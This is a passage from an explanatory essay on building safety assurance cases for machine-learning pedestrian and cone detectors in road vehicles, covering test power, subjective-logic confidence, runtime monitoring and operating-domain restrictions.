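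The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken and the program has no bug. According to Burton and Herd, it aims to identify as many of the conditions that trigger these hazards as possible, so that engineers can make them safe. It also requires acceptance criteria for each safety goal, such as an acceptable accident rate. This approach is closer to fault detection than a demand for representative data is, but an acceptable accident rate limits the risk from the vehicle and doesn't measure a test's power to detect faults. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, builds on the same approach. Citing either document doesn't show how likely a particular sample was to expose a fault, so the assurance case has to provide that evidence itself.

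In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which it is using as the basis for its rulemaking. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency opened a three-month consultation on a first proposal and planned a second proposal for 2026.

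The guidance sets objectives for the completeness and representativeness of data and for independent verification. Three contractors tested ways of meeting such objectives in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study whose conclusions don't bind the agency. They identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and tried methods on tables of numbers, images and speech. The methods gave little direct, quantifiable information about either property, and all needed expert analysis. The methods produced no helpful results for speech.

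So even representativeness, which sounds like the weaker requirement, is hard to prove. The test's power to detect one specified fault may be easier to measure, because a team can plant the fault, run the test repeatedly and count the rejections.

### An argument for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the requirement allows a pedestrian detector to miss at most 2% of all pedestrians and at most 5% of each of 20 rare subgroups, such as wheelchair users. No sample of practical size can reliably catch a detector that misses 5.1% of a subgroup, so the claim has to state a size of fault. It might read: "If a fault of a listed type made the detector miss at least 10% of a subgroup, the test would have failed it with a probability of at least 95%." The argument for this claim has five premises:

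1. The list contains the relevant types of fault.
2. The sample holds enough triggering inputs for each type.
3. The labels and the metric record the resulting errors.
4. The acceptance rule turns those errors into a fail.
5. The sample stayed out of development.

The list in the first premise can draw on a description of the operating domain, a hazard analysis, searches for weak subgroups and records of failures in use. It can't include faults that nobody thought of, but the team can limit its claim to listed faults, as above, and estimate how many types are missing. Two groups could make lists without consulting each other. If one names 30 types of fault and the other 24, with 20 in common, they have 34 between them. If the lists are independent and all types are equally easy to think of, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 20, or 36, so about two are missing. Engineers with similar training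 tend to overlook the same things, so the number missing is probably higher.

To support the second premise, the team can start by counting independent encounters with each subgroup. But 200 wheelchair users photographed by day may include no input that triggers a fault that appears only at night. The team can't identify the triggering inputs of a fault its detector doesn't have, so it needs detectors that have the fault. It could retrain the detector without images of wheelchair users, or without those taken at night, and check whether the test sample exposes the resulting fault. Ahmed and colleagues found that planted faults often differ from real ones, so also running the sample on earlier versions of the detector with known real faults would strengthen the evidence.

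The third premise needs a check that the metric counts seated people and a second round of labelling by annotators who see neither the original labels nor the detector's output. Both sets of annotators may still overlook the people who are hardest for the detector to find, and a few missing labels can change the verdict. Suppose the detector misses 24 of 200 wheelchair users, or 12%, and the rule allows 10 misses. If the annotators overlooked 15 of those 24 people, the test records only nine misses and the detector passes. The best remedy is to stage some of the scenes. If the team asks 50 people in dark clothes to cross a road at dusk, it knows how many people should be in the recordings even if the annotators overlook some of them.

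Arithmetic can establish the fourth premise. With 200 independent encounters per subgroup and at most 10 misses allowed in each, a detector that misses 10% of one subgroup fails about 99% of the time. But with 20 subgroups, a sound detector has 20 chances to fail. One that misses 3% of every subgroup, well within the limit, would fail in at least one of them 56% of the time. Managers who see good detectors rejected that often may start to overrule the test, which would make the premise false in practice. With 500 encounters per subgroup and 25 misses allowed, the detector that misses 3% would fail only about 10% of the time, and the test would still catch nearly every detector that misses 10% of a subgroup. This larger test needs 10,000 encounters with people from rare subgroups instead of 4,000.

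Access records and a separate test team can support the fifth premise. AMLAS requires a log of the measures that keep verification data away from developers. But AMLAS is iterative, so a failed verification can send the team back to collect more data or retrain. The developers then learn something about the sample even if they never see an image. A reasonable compromise is to tell them which subgroup failed, keep the images secret, and test the next version on new images of that subgroup.

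Even if all five premises hold, most of the remaining risk may come from faults outside the list. Suppose 30% of the team's detectors have a requirement-violating fault, and 80% of these faults are of the listed types. Suppose also that the test has a power of 95% for listed faults and 10% for the others, and that sound detectors always pass. By Bayes' rule, a detector that passes has an 8.6% chance of being faulty, and about four in five of the faulty detectors that pass have an unlisted fault. Raising the power for listed faults to 99% would only reduce the 8.6% to 7.5%, so the team would gain more by improving the list.

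### Confidence as a number

Some researchers attach a number to each claim in an assurance case. Subjective logic expresses an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* calculates them from $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

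$W$ is usually 2 and determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. A fourth number, the base rate $a$, is the probability assumed before any evidence and is usually 0.5. The expected probability is $b+au$.

For the cone detector's 2,334 hits and 106 misses, $r+s+W$ is 2,442, which gives the belief of 0.9558 and the uncertainty of 0.0008.

Collecting ten times as many cones of the same kind would lower the uncertainty to 0.00008, but it would not make a fault that none of them triggers any less likely.

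The belief value is also easy to misread, because it is close to the probability that the detector finds a cone, not the probability that the detector meets its requirement. The formula gives a belief of 0.9558 whether the required recall is at least 90% or at least 97%. Yet the counts would make it almost certain that the detector met the 90% requirement on cones like those in the sample, and would be strong evidence that it missed the 97% one.

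The paper adds uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the dataset, but it doesn't state how much or give a rule for deriving the amount. This amount affects the result far more than the sampling error does. If the added uncertainty is 0.1 and the other values shrink in proportion, the expected probability falls from 95.6% to 91.1%. With 0.2, it falls to 86.5%. The standard error from testing 2,440 cones is only 0.4 percentage points.

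The amount could be derived from the share of encounters that take place in conditions the sample lacks. If that share is 10%, the detector might find none or all of the cones in those encounters, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 86% to 96%. An added uncertainty of 0.1 expresses this range, because belief becomes 0.860 and belief plus uncertainty becomes 0.961. The expected value of 91.1% is in the middle only because the base rate is 0.5, which assumes that the detector finds half the cones in untested conditions.

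The 10% would still have to come from outside the sample. A single figure for the whole claim would also not show whether the detector meets a separate limit for a rare subgroup. An assessor should therefore see the 10%, its source, and what the conclusion would be without it.

### Monitoring the detector in use

A maker that can't show high detection power may try to catch failures on the road instead. The subjective-logic paper does this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to claims in the assurance case. In its example, a frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. The method counts violations over windows of ten frames. Belief in the performance claim rises slowly after a window with no violations, but any violation in a window triggers a penalty that immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief.

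The experiment ran in a simulator, which records the position of every cone. A car on the road has no record of the cones it has missed, so it couldn't calculate this indicator. The paper's rule also counts a frame without any cones as a success, so adding 1,000 such frames to the original counts would raise belief in the cone detector from 0.9558 to 0.9686. Leaving these frames out would correct this.

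A real car needs a substitute for the correct answer, such as a second sensor. If the lidar reports an obstacle where the camera detector reports nothing, the car can record the disagreement. Burton and Herd list comparing results with redundant calculations as one possible safeguard, and ask for evidence of the share of errors each safeguard catches.

Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a day, 0.1% of whom use wheelchairs, and its detector misses 80% of wheelchair users. It then misses eight wheelchair users a day on average. If the lidar check flags half of these misses, the check has a 98% chance of flagging at least one on the first day. A test of 1,000 random pedestrians is less likely to reveal even one miss.

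However, the fleet reveals the fault by failing to detect real people, so monitoring is acceptable only if something else stops the car in time. The maker must show that the lidar and the camera don't both miss the same people. It also has to deal with false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 1 pedestrian in 1,000, there are about ten false alarms and four real ones a day, and someone has to examine all 14 to notice that the real ones all involve wheelchairs.

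Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs instead of errors. Burton and Herd point out that unfamiliar inputs are hard to define, that the monitor is hard to test because such inputs are rare, and that it is hard to show how much they contribute to the failure rate. To prove that a monitor recognises wheelchair users as unfamiliar, a team would need images of wheelchair users, which it could use to test the detector directly.

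### Restricting where the detector works

A maker can also keep the detector out of conditions that its test sample didn't cover well. In an AMLAS example, the team assumes that its pedestrian detector will operate only in daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control to a human driver if it gets too dark.

The worse the detector performs in the dark, the better the light monitor has to be. Suppose 20% of pedestrian encounters are in the dark, and the detector misses 30% of those pedestrians and 1% of the others. Without the restriction, it misses 6.8% overall. To keep the detector's miss rate within 2% for the encounters it still handles, the monitor must recognise about 86% of the dark encounters. Recognising all of 20 independent dark encounters in a test would support that figure at 95% confidence, which is much easier than showing that the detector itself works at night.

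The maker then has to show that the handover to the driver works. In the Tempe crash, the safety driver was looking at her phone, and a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may need several seconds to react. The restriction leaves the driver to handle one-fifth of the pedestrian encounters, so the assurance case has to include them.

A restriction works only if the car can recognise the excluded condition without relying on the pedestrian detector. The maker can therefore restrict use by light level, speed, location or rain. It can't exclude encounters with wheelchair users this way, because the car would have to detect a wheelchair user before it could apply the restriction. The maker could allow the car only on roads without pedestrians, but the car would then have little need for the detector.

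Burton and Herd suggest changing the task for such cases, so that the function has to detect every obstacle, human or not. A wheelchair user would then count as an obstacle even if the function didn't recognise a person. The new task needs its own test sample, and the car would lose information that it uses to predict movement. The software in the Tempe crash already got that prediction wrong.

Burton and Herd conclude that current methods can't produce a convincing safety argument if the environment, the task and the workings of the function are all highly uncertain. They recommend starting with strict limits and relaxing them as evidence from use accumulates, or tightening them if that evidence contradicts earlier assumptions. For example, a year of safe daytime driving could justify allowing a car onto busier streets during the day, but not at night, because daytime driving can't reveal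 a fault that appears only in the dark.
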